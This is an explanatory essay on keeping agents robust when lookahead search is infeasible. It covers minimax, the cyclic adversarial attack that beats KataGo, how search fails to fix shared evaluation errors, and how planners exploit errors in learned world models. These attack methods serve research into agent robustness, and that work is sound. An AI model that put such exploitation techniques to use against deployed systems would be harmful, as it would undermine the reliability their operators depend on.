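# Keeping agents robust where lookahead search is infeasible

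## Lookahead search and the domains that rule it out

In lookahead search, an agent chooses an action by first exploring the sequences of actions and outcomes that could follow it. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s. Search can make an agent more robust, meaning that the agent performs acceptably against adversaries, in unfamiliar conditions and during rare events, not only on average. For example, a program that checks its opponent's best reply before moving is harder to trap than one that judges moves without looking ahead. But many agents cannot search, so their designers instead use learned models of the world, short plans that the agent keeps revising, groups of models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, training on hard cases, and rules for stopping and handing over to a person.

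A commuter driving to work can cross a drawbridge or take the ring road. The commuter is the *agent*, who observes and acts. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the car's location, the time, and whether the bridge is up. An *action* is a choice available in that state, here the bridge or the ring road. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. "Always take the bridge" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images into steering. *Reward* is the score that follows each action, such as minus one for every minute on the road. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and a *value function* is an estimate of it. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

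One equation ties these together. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, gives it in the form due to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here a is the action the policy picks in state s, R is the reward, and P is the transition dynamics. The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the bridge route takes 10 minutes, but on one morning in five the bridge is up and adds 20. With γ at 1 and a reward of −1 per minute, the value of setting off for the bridge is −(10 + 0.2 × 20), or −14. The ring road always takes 16 minutes, so its value is −16, and the bridge is better on average. A commuter who would lose their job by taking more than 20 minutes should still use the ring road, because the bridge route takes 30 minutes one morning in five.

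### Searching a small tree

The calculation changes when there is an opponent. In a small example from Plaat, the player has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each, so the tree of possibilities ends in nine positions. Their scores for the player are 6, 1 and 2 after the first move; 3, 4 and 2 after the second; and 1, 6 and 5 after the third. Working backwards from the end, the opponent will pick the lowest score in each group, which leaves 1, 2 and 1. The player therefore chooses the second move, since its score of 2 is the highest of these.

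This procedure, *minimax*, gives a different answer from averaging. The three groups average 3, 3 and 4, so a player who expected random replies would choose the third move and get 1 against a competent opponent. The move minimax chooses guarantees at least 2, provided that the tree contains every reply and the nine scores are right. Much of the trouble with search in practice arises when one or both of these conditions fail.

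The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the same method for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon recognized that no machine could follow the tree to the end of the game. The program must stop after a fixed number of moves, its *planning horizon*, and score the positions it has reached with a rough formula. Shannon's formula counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. A formula of this kind works only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side appears to be a queen ahead until the other recaptures. The program therefore has to search through the captures before it applies the formula.

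The obstacle to lookahead search is the size of the tree. If each position offers b continuations (the *branching factor*) and the game lasts d moves, the tree holds about b to the power d sequences, which is 3², or nine, in the small example. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual values of b and d for chess and Go. For StarCraft, a strategy game in which each player commands an army in real time, *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues) gives a deliberately low estimate of 50 to 200 units with about ten possible actions each.

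| Game | Options per move (b) | Moves (d) | Sequences (b to the power d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | about 80 | about 10¹²³ |
| Go | about 250 | about 150 | about 10³⁶⁰ |
| StarCraft | 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ | about 36,000 | at least a 1 followed by 1.8 million zeros |

Shannon assumed slightly fewer moves per position and estimated 10¹²⁰ move sequences for chess. He wrote that a machine checking one sequence every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but his figures give more than 10¹⁰⁶ years.

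Alpha-beta pruning skips replies that can no longer affect the choice at the top of the tree. Plaat shows that in the best case it cuts a tree of a million end positions to about a thousand, which lets a program look twice as far ahead for the same effort. A computer a thousand times faster lets a plain chess search look only roughly one extra move ahead for each side, because with about 35 legal moves per position, those two moves multiply the tree by 35², or 1,225. Chance enlarges the tree further, because each action can then lead to several possible states. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) gives the example of an attack in a wargame, where random damage to both sides and the results of morale checks all multiply the branches.

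### What search needs

Lookahead search needs a model that the agent can query and reset, a manageable number of options, time to compute, and a usable evaluation of the positions reached. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) lists nearly the same requirements for game programs: a state representation, a "forward model" that returns the state resulting from an action, and an evaluation function.

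Lookahead search needs a model that can return to earlier states, because to compare two moves, a program has to try one, go back to the starting position and try the other. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) calls this *reversible* access to the dynamics, meaning that the planner can query any state, in any order, any number of times. Acting in the world gives only *irreversible* access. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an agent without a model has to continue from the state its last action led to.

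Lookahead search needs known rules or an accurate simulator, and a robot hand closing on an object it has never touched has neither. Whether a bag of oranges slips or holds depends on friction and on how the weight shifts inside, and a camera shows neither. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, wrote that this requirement had kept lookahead out of robotics and industrial control. A robot can instead learn a *world model*, which predicts what follows from an action, but *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction errors still compound from step to step and that transferring what a robot learned in simulation to real machines remains difficult.

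A program can in principle simulate StarCraft, but the game offers too many options to search. In *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games*, Ontañón (2017) shows how fast these options multiply when a player commands many units at once. Ten units with five actions each allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint moves. In a much simplified game, one ordinary-looking position with nine units a side gave one player 1,008,288 choices. Search methods that sample only a few branches also struggle, because they can take far fewer samples than there are possible first moves.

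Time limits lookahead search for a vehicle in traffic. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds, the time Silver and colleagues gave the Go programs in their 2016 tournament for each move. Their main move-choosing network took 3 milliseconds to pick a move. If a braking decision is due in 50 milliseconds, a network of that speed can run about sixteen times in succession, which is enough to react well but far too few to explore a search tree. Today's chips are faster, but a driving system also needs some of that time to work out what is around it.

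A software agent that handles someone's e-mail and payments may have plenty of time and only a few sensible options, but it cannot take its actions back. It cannot send a message, see how the recipient responds, unsend it and try another wording. Simulated robots can face a simpler version of the same problem. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), one robot could knock the puck it was meant to push out of its own reach, and two others could jump off a cliff; each then stayed stuck until it called for a reset from outside. A software agent can sometimes practise on a copy, such as a duplicated folder that an engineer can restore, but it has no copy of the recipient. The agent also lacks a usable evaluation. A chess program can count pieces, but there is no similarly simple way to tell whether a half-finished negotiation over a refund is going well.

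None of these barriers is absolute. Go once seemed out of reach because nobody had a good way to score its positions. Silver and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate who was winning, which let the search stop early, and another to propose likely moves, which let it ignore most others. Their program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015, when many expected such a result to be at least a decade away. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than the computer Deep Blue had in its chess match against Garry Kasparov, and did not need to search most of the roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences in Go's game tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues then removed the need for known rules in Atari video games with MuZero, a program that learns a model and uses it to search. Whether search is feasible for a task therefore depends on the models, evaluations and computing time available,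 and can change as they improve.

Even where lookahead search remains infeasible, an agent can play well without it. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, an agent that faced about 10²⁶ possible commands at each step. (This figure is smaller than the survey's because AlphaStar issues one command at a time instead of ordering every unit at once.) AlphaStar relied on a trained policy that turns observations directly into commands, and it rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The games leave open whether it was also robust, because AlphaStar played anonymously and, as Vinyals and colleagues note, the games did not directly measure how far opponents could exploit it over repeated play.

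### What can go wrong, and what the agent does not know

A *deliberate adversary* looks for the situations an agent handles worst and steers play towards them, so the agent's average performance is a poor guide to how it will fare against one. KataGo, a Go program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (lookahead by sampling), plays far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. These opponents, which lose to human amateurs, won by learning to provoke a particular blunder in KataGo's play.

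*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets, and it can occur without an adversary. If the commuter noted when the bridge opened all winter, those notes will be misleading in July, when the sailing boats are out. Vinyals and colleagues expect a similar problem in real applications, where agents may meet strategies and edge cases that nobody anticipated.

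*Rare chance events* can do harm even in familiar conditions with no adversary, and a planner that works with averages may be unable to detect them. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a version of this using two environments, each with a choice between a crossing and a detour. The crossing always succeeds in one environment, but in the other it leads with probability p to a state with no way out. The proof makes the average predicted next state identical in both, so a planner that receives only averages acts the same way in both and loses time in at least one. If an episode lasts L steps and the crossing takes T, where T is longer than the planning horizon, the two losses add up to at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down. With L at 200, T at 40 and p at 0.1, that is 8 steps. The size of the loss matters less than its cause, which is that averaging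 removed the spread of outcomes, and with it any sign of the danger, before planning began.

What an agent can do about this depends on the kind of uncertainty it faces. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. A commuter new to the town has epistemic uncertainty about how often the bridge opens. If the true rate is one morning in five, an estimate based on 25 mornings of notes has a typical error of 8 percentage points, which falls to 2 points after 400 mornings. The uncertainty about whether the bridge will be up tomorrow is aleatoric, and it is as much a matter of chance after 400 mornings as it was at the start.

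It makes sense to gather data, go carefully or ask someone when the problem is ignorance, but a commuter facing chance can only choose a route whose bad days are bearable. The line between ignorance and chance depends on what the agent can observe. If the bridge opens by the tide table, the commuter's uncertainty is ignorance, even if it looked like chance, and reading the table removes it.

Rare events tend to involve both kinds. Suppose the bridge jams for the whole day on one morning in a thousand. Chance determines which morning it is, but the commuter also has to learn that jams happen at all, and there is about a two in three chance that 400 mornings of notes won't include one.

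## How much robustness search gives in Go

Go is a good game for measuring how much search adds to robustness, because the Go program KataGo has public code and networks, and users can set how much it searches before each move. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point that touches it.

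KataGo uses one neural network where AlphaGo used two. The network's *policy head* gives each possible next move a probability, and its *value head* estimates the chance of winning. Without search, KataGo chooses moves using only the policy head, and Wang and colleagues rate its play as that of a weak professional. With search, it uses both heads to build a tree of future positions.

The tree grows by one position at a time. The program starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which it evaluates with the network and adds to the tree. Each of these trips is a *visit*. Wherever it is KataGo's turn on the way down, the program follows the move c with the highest value of

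V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V̄(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after c, and π(c) is the policy head's probability for c. S is the number of positions in the tree from this point down, S(c) is the number that follow c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good evaluations so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy head gives high probability and that the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the search favours low values instead. When the search ends, KataGo is most likely to play the move with the most visits.

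Search also shapes the network. KataGo learns by playing against itself. The policy head learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict who won. The network therefore trains mostly on the kinds of position that two copies of KataGo produce.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses that this self-play had missed. They froze a KataGo network, the *victim*, and trained a second program, the *adversary*, on games against it. The adversary started with random weights and trained only on its own turns, so that it would learn to beat the victim, not copy it. It could query the victim's network but not read its weights. When the adversary's search reached one of the victim's turns, it sampled a move from the victim's policy head.

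An adversary that loses every game learns little, so its training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time it won often enough. After the adversary had learned to beat the strongest network playing without search, Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary used only 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo. It induced the victim to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules, then passed as well, which ended the game. This worked in 99.9% of games against a victim without search. In a separate test with a slightly weaker setting, the adversary's win rate fell from 100% with no search to 15% at eight visits, and the trick no longer worked at 32 visits or more. A little search stops the trick because even a tiny tree can include both passes, and where a branch reaches the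 end of the game, the program uses the real result instead of the network's estimate.

Wang and colleagues then barred the victim from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, and trained a second adversary. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it discovered the *cyclic attack*. *Game analysis*, a commentary by the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, follows one such game against a victim using 1,600 visits. By move 9 the victim's estimated chance of winning was above 90%. From move 20 the adversary built a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead to the victim, as it would have to a human. At move 74 the adversary began using those stones to surround the victim's nearby stones, which had joined into a ring. Until move 189 the victim could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. It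 played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which rarely occur in normal play.

After more than 2,300 games against amateurs on a public server, the adversary ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. This is good evidence that it exploits a particular weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

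Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. Pelrine learned the attack from the game records and did far better, beating both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the public server, and won again after giving it a nine-stone head start. By comparison, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, had a two-stone head start when he became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, in July 2026.

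### What happened as the victim searched more

Wang and colleagues ran the finished cyclic adversary, at 600 visits per move, against victims with increasing amounts of search.

| Victim's visits per move | Passing defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
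| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

Search increases KataGo's strength much faster than its robustness. Wang and colleagues estimate that the first 512 visits add about 1,760 points to its Elo rating, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 25,000 games for each one it loses. Yet even at 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate is only about 4 percentage points lower than it is against the network without search.

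The adversary loses more often against far more search. Its win rates of 82% and 72% come from 50 games each (41 and 36 wins), so chance could easily explain the difference between them, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for chance to explain. The last row may understate how much search helps, because Wang and colleagues ran it on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in reasonable time, and more threads tend to weaken play at a fixed number of visits. That much search is already impractical, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

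The adversary's win rate could fall as the victim searches more even if the victim judges the rings no better. The victim might form fewer rings, and the adversary, which predicts the victim's replies from the policy head alone, predicts them less accurately. To avoid both problems, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that the victim, KataGo, had lost, each at its last chance to win, and let it search them for longer. It chose wrongly in all ten at the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in two at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000, so search does improve its judgement.

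But the adversary can respond with deeper traps. When an earlier adversary beat a victim using 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after the victim's last chance to escape. When the final adversary beat a victim using ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, about a hundred times what computer tournaments typically allow. It still chose a losing move in all five.

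### Why search corrects some mistakes and repeats others

Search corrects a policy by checking what its moves lead to. If the policy head gives a high probability to a move that loses a group three turns later, the visits that follow that move return low values, the move's average value drops, and later visits go to other moves. This works only if the tree reaches the bad consequence, as it did with the passing trick, or the network predicts it.

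In the cyclic attack, the capture is often too many moves away for the search tree to reach. The positions it does reach still contain the ring, and the value head misevaluates the ring in them as it did at the start. Averaging thousands of evaluations cancels only their random errors, so the error they share remains.

The policy head can make matters worse by steering visits away from the moves that matter. Suppose α is 1 and the program's provisional value for an untried move is 0.2 below that of the favourite. Ignoring the favourite's own small bonus, the formula sends a visit to the untried move only when π(c) times the square root of S exceeds 0.2. If the policy head gives the move a probability of one in a thousand, that takes about 40,000 visits. At one in ten thousand it takes four million, and a trap several moves deep may contain more than one such move. In an online discussion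 of *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post by the research group FAR.AI about later attacks, one commenter guessed that search misses the collapse because it neglects moves in this way.

Games with exact solutions can show how far the network limits the search. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs of KataGo's general type on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take turns removing blocks of squares from a grid and whoever takes the last corner loses. Perfect solvers checked every move. The programs chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time in Connect Four and 60.9% and 47.4% of the time on two Chomp boards, and in 60 games of each they never played a perfect game. Kong and colleagues then added the solvers' best moves to the network's training without changing the search procedure. The rates rose to 84.9%, 94.8% and 100%, so in Chomp, at least,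 the main obstacle was what the network had learned.

### Newer tests of search

KataGo's developers have since replaced the networks in the 2023 results with versions trained partly on cyclic positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) trained new adversaries against such hardened networks. They use the term *inference-compute robustness* for an agent's ability to overcome its weaknesses by computing more during play, and found that it varies greatly with the attack. One adversary won 81% of games against a hardened victim at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another still won 42% against the same victim at 65,536 visits, and a third won 56% against KataGo's May 2024 network at the same number of visits.

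Search seems to help a hardened network more than it helped the 2022 network. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that a new cyclic adversary beat the hardened December 2023 network in 65% of games when the network used 4,096 visits, and in 27% when it used 65,536. The 2022 network still lost 82% of games at a million visits. Outside games, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) similarly found that extra computation improved robustness more in models that were already robust.

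The most recent direct test, Rubin's *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), uses the card game Legends of Code and Magic, whose champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin trained networks to imitate leading programs and added a search that repeatedly guesses the opponent's hidden cards, tries out plans for a whole turn against each guess, simulates one reply, and scores the result. Search raised one network's win rate against ByteRL from 26.8% to 51.35%.

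Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each defender. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL, 61.9% against a search agent that used 16 guesses, and 69.3% against one that used 64. This suggests that search helped, but the search agents and ByteRL had different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search. More search did not bring more robustness here, but the gap between 16 and 64 guesses may be noise because there was only one training run per defender.

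When information is hidden, search can even make an agent easier to exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a coin game. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. If the first player chooses heads two-thirds of the time, they earn two-thirds on average whatever the opponent does. Suppose the first player now searches for a better strategy, assuming that the opponent also chooses heads two-thirds of the time. Every strategy earns two-thirds on average against that opponent, so the search may settle on always choosing heads. An opponent who switches to tails will then leave the first player with nothing.

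The remedy they describe drops the fixed assumption. At the start of the search, the simulated opponent can either play on or take a payoff equal to the most it could have earned against the agent's original strategy. If the program solves this modified game exactly, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. Programs for large games only approximate the solution, which weakens the guarantee.

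### The jobs a replacement must do

An agent that cannot search needs another way to predict the consequences of an action before taking it, and a way to overrule the policy's first choice when those consequences look bad. It should also be able to use extra computation to become more reliable, so that an operator who can wait gets a safer decision.

Search is bad at a fourth job, detecting when its own evaluations are unreliable. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. In one game in *Game analysis*, its estimate went from 91% at move 248 to under 1% at move 250 and back above 99% at move 254, and the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. A warning that the ring was unlike anything in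 its training would have helped KataGo more than another million visits, because KataGo was far enough ahead to use a move to make the ring safe and still win easily.

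## Planning with learned models, and how planners exploit their errors

An agent that has no rules or simulator to search can learn a world model from a log of *transitions*, each recording a state, the agent's action, the reward, and the next state. The commuter's notebook is such a log if its entries read like "8:05, rain, took the bridge, 30 minutes". Engineers train a neural network on the log until it assigns high probabilities to the recorded outcomes.

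A robot's log contains camera images, and a single image leaves out important facts such as how fast an object is moving. In the usual solution, described by Zidan and colleagues, an *encoder* network compresses recent images and actions into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, and the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward. To look further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input, which produces a rollout.

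The recorded data limits what the model can learn. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the world model of Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They sampled the recordings evenly instead of favouring successful ones, because a model that sees mostly successes will tend to predict success whatever the agent does. Recordings that show only the screen are useful too. On one measure of image accuracy, a model given the players' keystrokes and mouse movements for only 100 of the hours gained 85% of the benefit of having them for every hour. On another measure, it gained the full benefit.

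An agent can practise inside a world model and then act from the policy it learned, or it can consult the model before each action.

### Practising inside the model

DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), trains its policy on rollouts from a learned world model. It plays the real game for a while, adds the transitions to its log, and updates the world model. It then generates rollouts in which the policy picks the actions and the model predicts the results. A value function estimates the reward still to come when each rollout stops. Training reinforces the actions in rollouts that went better than the value function had estimated. When the agent plays the real game again, it runs only the policy, which is much faster than searching.

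An experienced human takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to collect a diamond in Minecraft. Every DreamerV3 agent collected at least one during training, while none of the agents using other methods did. But after 100 million steps of play, DreamerV3 collected a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

Dreamer 4 never played the game before its test. It learned to predict the recordings, then to imitate the players, and finally improved its policy on rollouts from its learned model. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and it collected a diamond, its goal, in 0.7% of games. A general vision-language model that Hafner and colleagues trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Training on rollouts also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially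 at the harder milestones. These results are strong evidence that an agent can learn new skills without interacting with the real environment, but Dreamer 4 does not yet reach its goal dependably.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained three policies entirely inside world models, then ran them on real robots without further training. A robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position, a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a football goal, and a humanoid lifted a box by its flexible handle. The world models needed 4, 12 and 20.9 hours of robot data respectively. Learning the handle's behaviour from recordings is an advantage because soft handles are difficult to simulate from the laws of physics.

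### Searching inside the model

MuZero uses its model before each move. Schrittwieser and colleagues built it from three networks. A representation network turns recent observations into a latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next latent state. A prediction network estimates the value of each latent state and assigns a probability to each next action. MuZero uses the three networks to grow a search tree much as KataGo does, except that every position in the tree is a latent state, which gives the search the reversible access it needs.

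Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the networks on stretches of recorded play. They ran the dynamics network through five of the actions MuZero had chosen, then adjusted all three networks to match the rewards MuZero had received, the returns that followed, and the move probabilities its search had produced. This training does not require the latent state to reproduce the screen, so a driving model trained this way could ignore clouds that did not affect the journey.

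MuZero slightly exceeded its predecessor AlphaZero in Go and matched it in chess and shogi (Japanese chess), although only AlphaZero was given the rules. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it gained as much from ten-second searches as AlphaZero did with a perfect model. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulated action sequences per decision. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari. If so, the model's accuracy limits how much extra computing time can improve decisions.

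*OptionZero* (2025) extends this design by letting the search consider learned sequences of actions as well as single ones. But *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that model errors can still bias the search over long horizons, and that tree search suits discrete choices, such as chess moves, better than continuous ones, such as the angle of a robot's wrist.

Some robot systems now use one world model for both training the policy and planning. In *DexWAC* (2026), a policy proposes several short action sequences, the world model predicts where each will end, and a value function scores those end points. The program executes the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. The world model also serves as a simulator for improving the policy. It is trained on the policy's failures as well as its successes and expert demonstrations, because without examples of dropped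 objects, for instance, it would have little basis for predicting a drop.

*Physical AI* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction affects the choice of the next action when the model is used for planning, but changes the policy and the value function when the model is used for practice, so it can affect many later actions.

### Errors that grow along a rollout

In a rollout, the model's predictions become its inputs, so an early error affects every later prediction. Depending on the system, the same small error can be harmless or ruinous. Suppose a ball rolls along the crest of a ridge. At each step the model misplaces it by another centimetre to the same side, and the slope enlarges any existing error by 10%. The prediction is off by 16 centimetres after 10 steps and by more than 11 metres after 50. If the ball rolls along a gutter whose sides shrink existing errors by 10% per step, the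 prediction is never off by more than 10 centimetres.

*SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of small four-rotor drones, runs a model once with the true past states as inputs and once with the model's own predictions. The difference between the two errors shows how much feeding predictions back into the model increases its error. A model that predicted latent states accumulated error more slowly than one that predicted the drone's motion directly.

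Compounding model errors can harm a policy within a few steps. In experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained in one-step models performed clearly worse as the rollouts grew from one step to five. A model that predicted the whole sequence at once reduced the problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. Tasks that involve contact are especially hard because a tiny error can change everything that follows. For example, an error of a millimetre can determine whether a gripper catches a handle or misses it.

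Hafner and colleagues tested the accuracy of Dreamer 4's model by having a person play inside it with a mouse and keyboard. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, where large structures tended to appear after the player had placed a few blocks. The new model could stay consistent only with the last 9.6 seconds of play. The test was also lenient, because the player was just trying to complete the tasks, and an optimiser searching for high scores tests a model much more severely.

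### How an optimiser finds a model's mistakes

Suppose the commuter's world model estimates the driving times of 100 routes, all of which really take 20 minutes. The estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The lowest estimate will be about 15 minutes, and with 10,000 routes it will be about 12 minutes. Searching more routes turns up larger errors even though the model is just as accurate as before.

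The commuter loses nothing here, because every route takes the same time. But suppose the map also shows a farm track that isn't in the notebook, and the model's estimate for it is 11 minutes. The planner will choose the track *because* the model is wrong about it, and the car will get stuck in the mud. This is model exploitation, which *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) identifies as the characteristic failure of robot systems that use a model to propose or rehearse behaviour. Ordinary optimisation is enough to find the error, even without an adversary.

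Training a policy in a learned model can make this worse, because as the policy improves, it reaches states that the original policy never visited and the log does not cover. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robot-training system, World-VLA-Loop, that therefore retrains its model on the updated policy's behaviour.

Amigo and colleagues improved their models by letting policies exploit them. They let training find policies that earned unrealistically high scores, ran those policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the model further on the recordings. The humanoid went through seven such rounds, which supplied 4.4 of its 20.9 hours of data. A person also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to find regions it predicted badly. This method suits a robot that can fail safely at a table, but it would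 be reckless for a car in traffic or an agent that makes payments.

Designers can instead keep the policy close to familiar behaviour. During Dreamer 4's practice, Hafner and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the policy that had learned to imitate human players, and penalised the new policy for departing from it. The penalty keeps the agent near situations that the recordings cover, but it also makes good, unusual strategies harder to discover. Other designs penalise uncertain predictions directly.

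### Why short rollouts limit the damage

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how far a policy's real performance can fall below its performance in the model. Their answer depends on the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is the total that an agent would collect from a reward of 1 at every step, once γ has discounted the later ones. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The main term in their bound is

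2γ · r · (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)²

Here r is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's error on the data it learned from, and ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. The horizon is squared because a longer rollout has more steps where an error can occur, and each error can affect more later steps. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this term about a hundred times larger.

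Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) avoids long rollouts by starting short ones from states in the log. The program picks a recorded state, lets the policy act in the model for k steps, and stores the predicted transitions. It repeats this from many other states and trains the policy on the results. A robot's task may last 1,000 steps, but five-step rollouts can still cover all of it because they start from every part of the log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this kind of training often uses 5 to 20 times as many predicted transitions as real ones, and that the real ones remain essential for keeping the policy grounded in the real environment.

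The original worst-case bound for these short rollouts is best when their length, k, is zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more data, and when the measured error is low enough, the revised bound is best with rollouts of at least one step.

The experiments support short rollouts more directly. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping k at 1 still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps produced worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

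Short rollouts also seem to reduce exploitation. Janner and colleagues found that the hopping robot's predicted and real rewards agreed closely. In their other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real rewards, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) similarly reports small differences between predicted and actual rewards for a simulated two-link pendulum, and attributes them to a short horizon and frequent replanning. Both checks cover simple machines with accurate models, so they do not show that short rollouts would be enough for a robot handling unfamiliar objects. MBPO also used several models together, which may account for part of its success.

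A short rollout cannot reveal dangers that lie beyond its last step. If a trap closes at step 50 and the rollout stops at step 5, the agent can detect the trap only through its value function, which was trained on the same log as the model. KataGo's search had the same weakness against the cyclic attack.

### When a wrong model reverses a ranking

A model can be inaccurate without doing any harm. If it overestimates every route by 10 minutes, the commuter still picks the fastest one. If it underestimates a single route by 3 minutes, the commuter may pick the wrong one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of exploitation on this difference. Let J(π, T) be the total discounted reward that policy π can expect in a world with transition dynamics T. Two sets of dynamics, T for the real world and T′ for the model, are *exploitable* if there are two policies π and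 π′ such that

J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T′) > J(π, T′)

In other words, π is better in reality, but the model ranks π′ higher.

The main result is that such a pair of policies exists whenever the set of available policies contains an *open subset*, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as reality does, and cases where all the policies are equally good in the model or all are equally good in reality.

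If a small change to a policy raises the reward in reality but lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. To avoid such pairs, the same small changes must raise the reward in both reality and the model everywhere in the open subset. J is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. A model that agrees with reality in the open subset must therefore rank all policies correctly.

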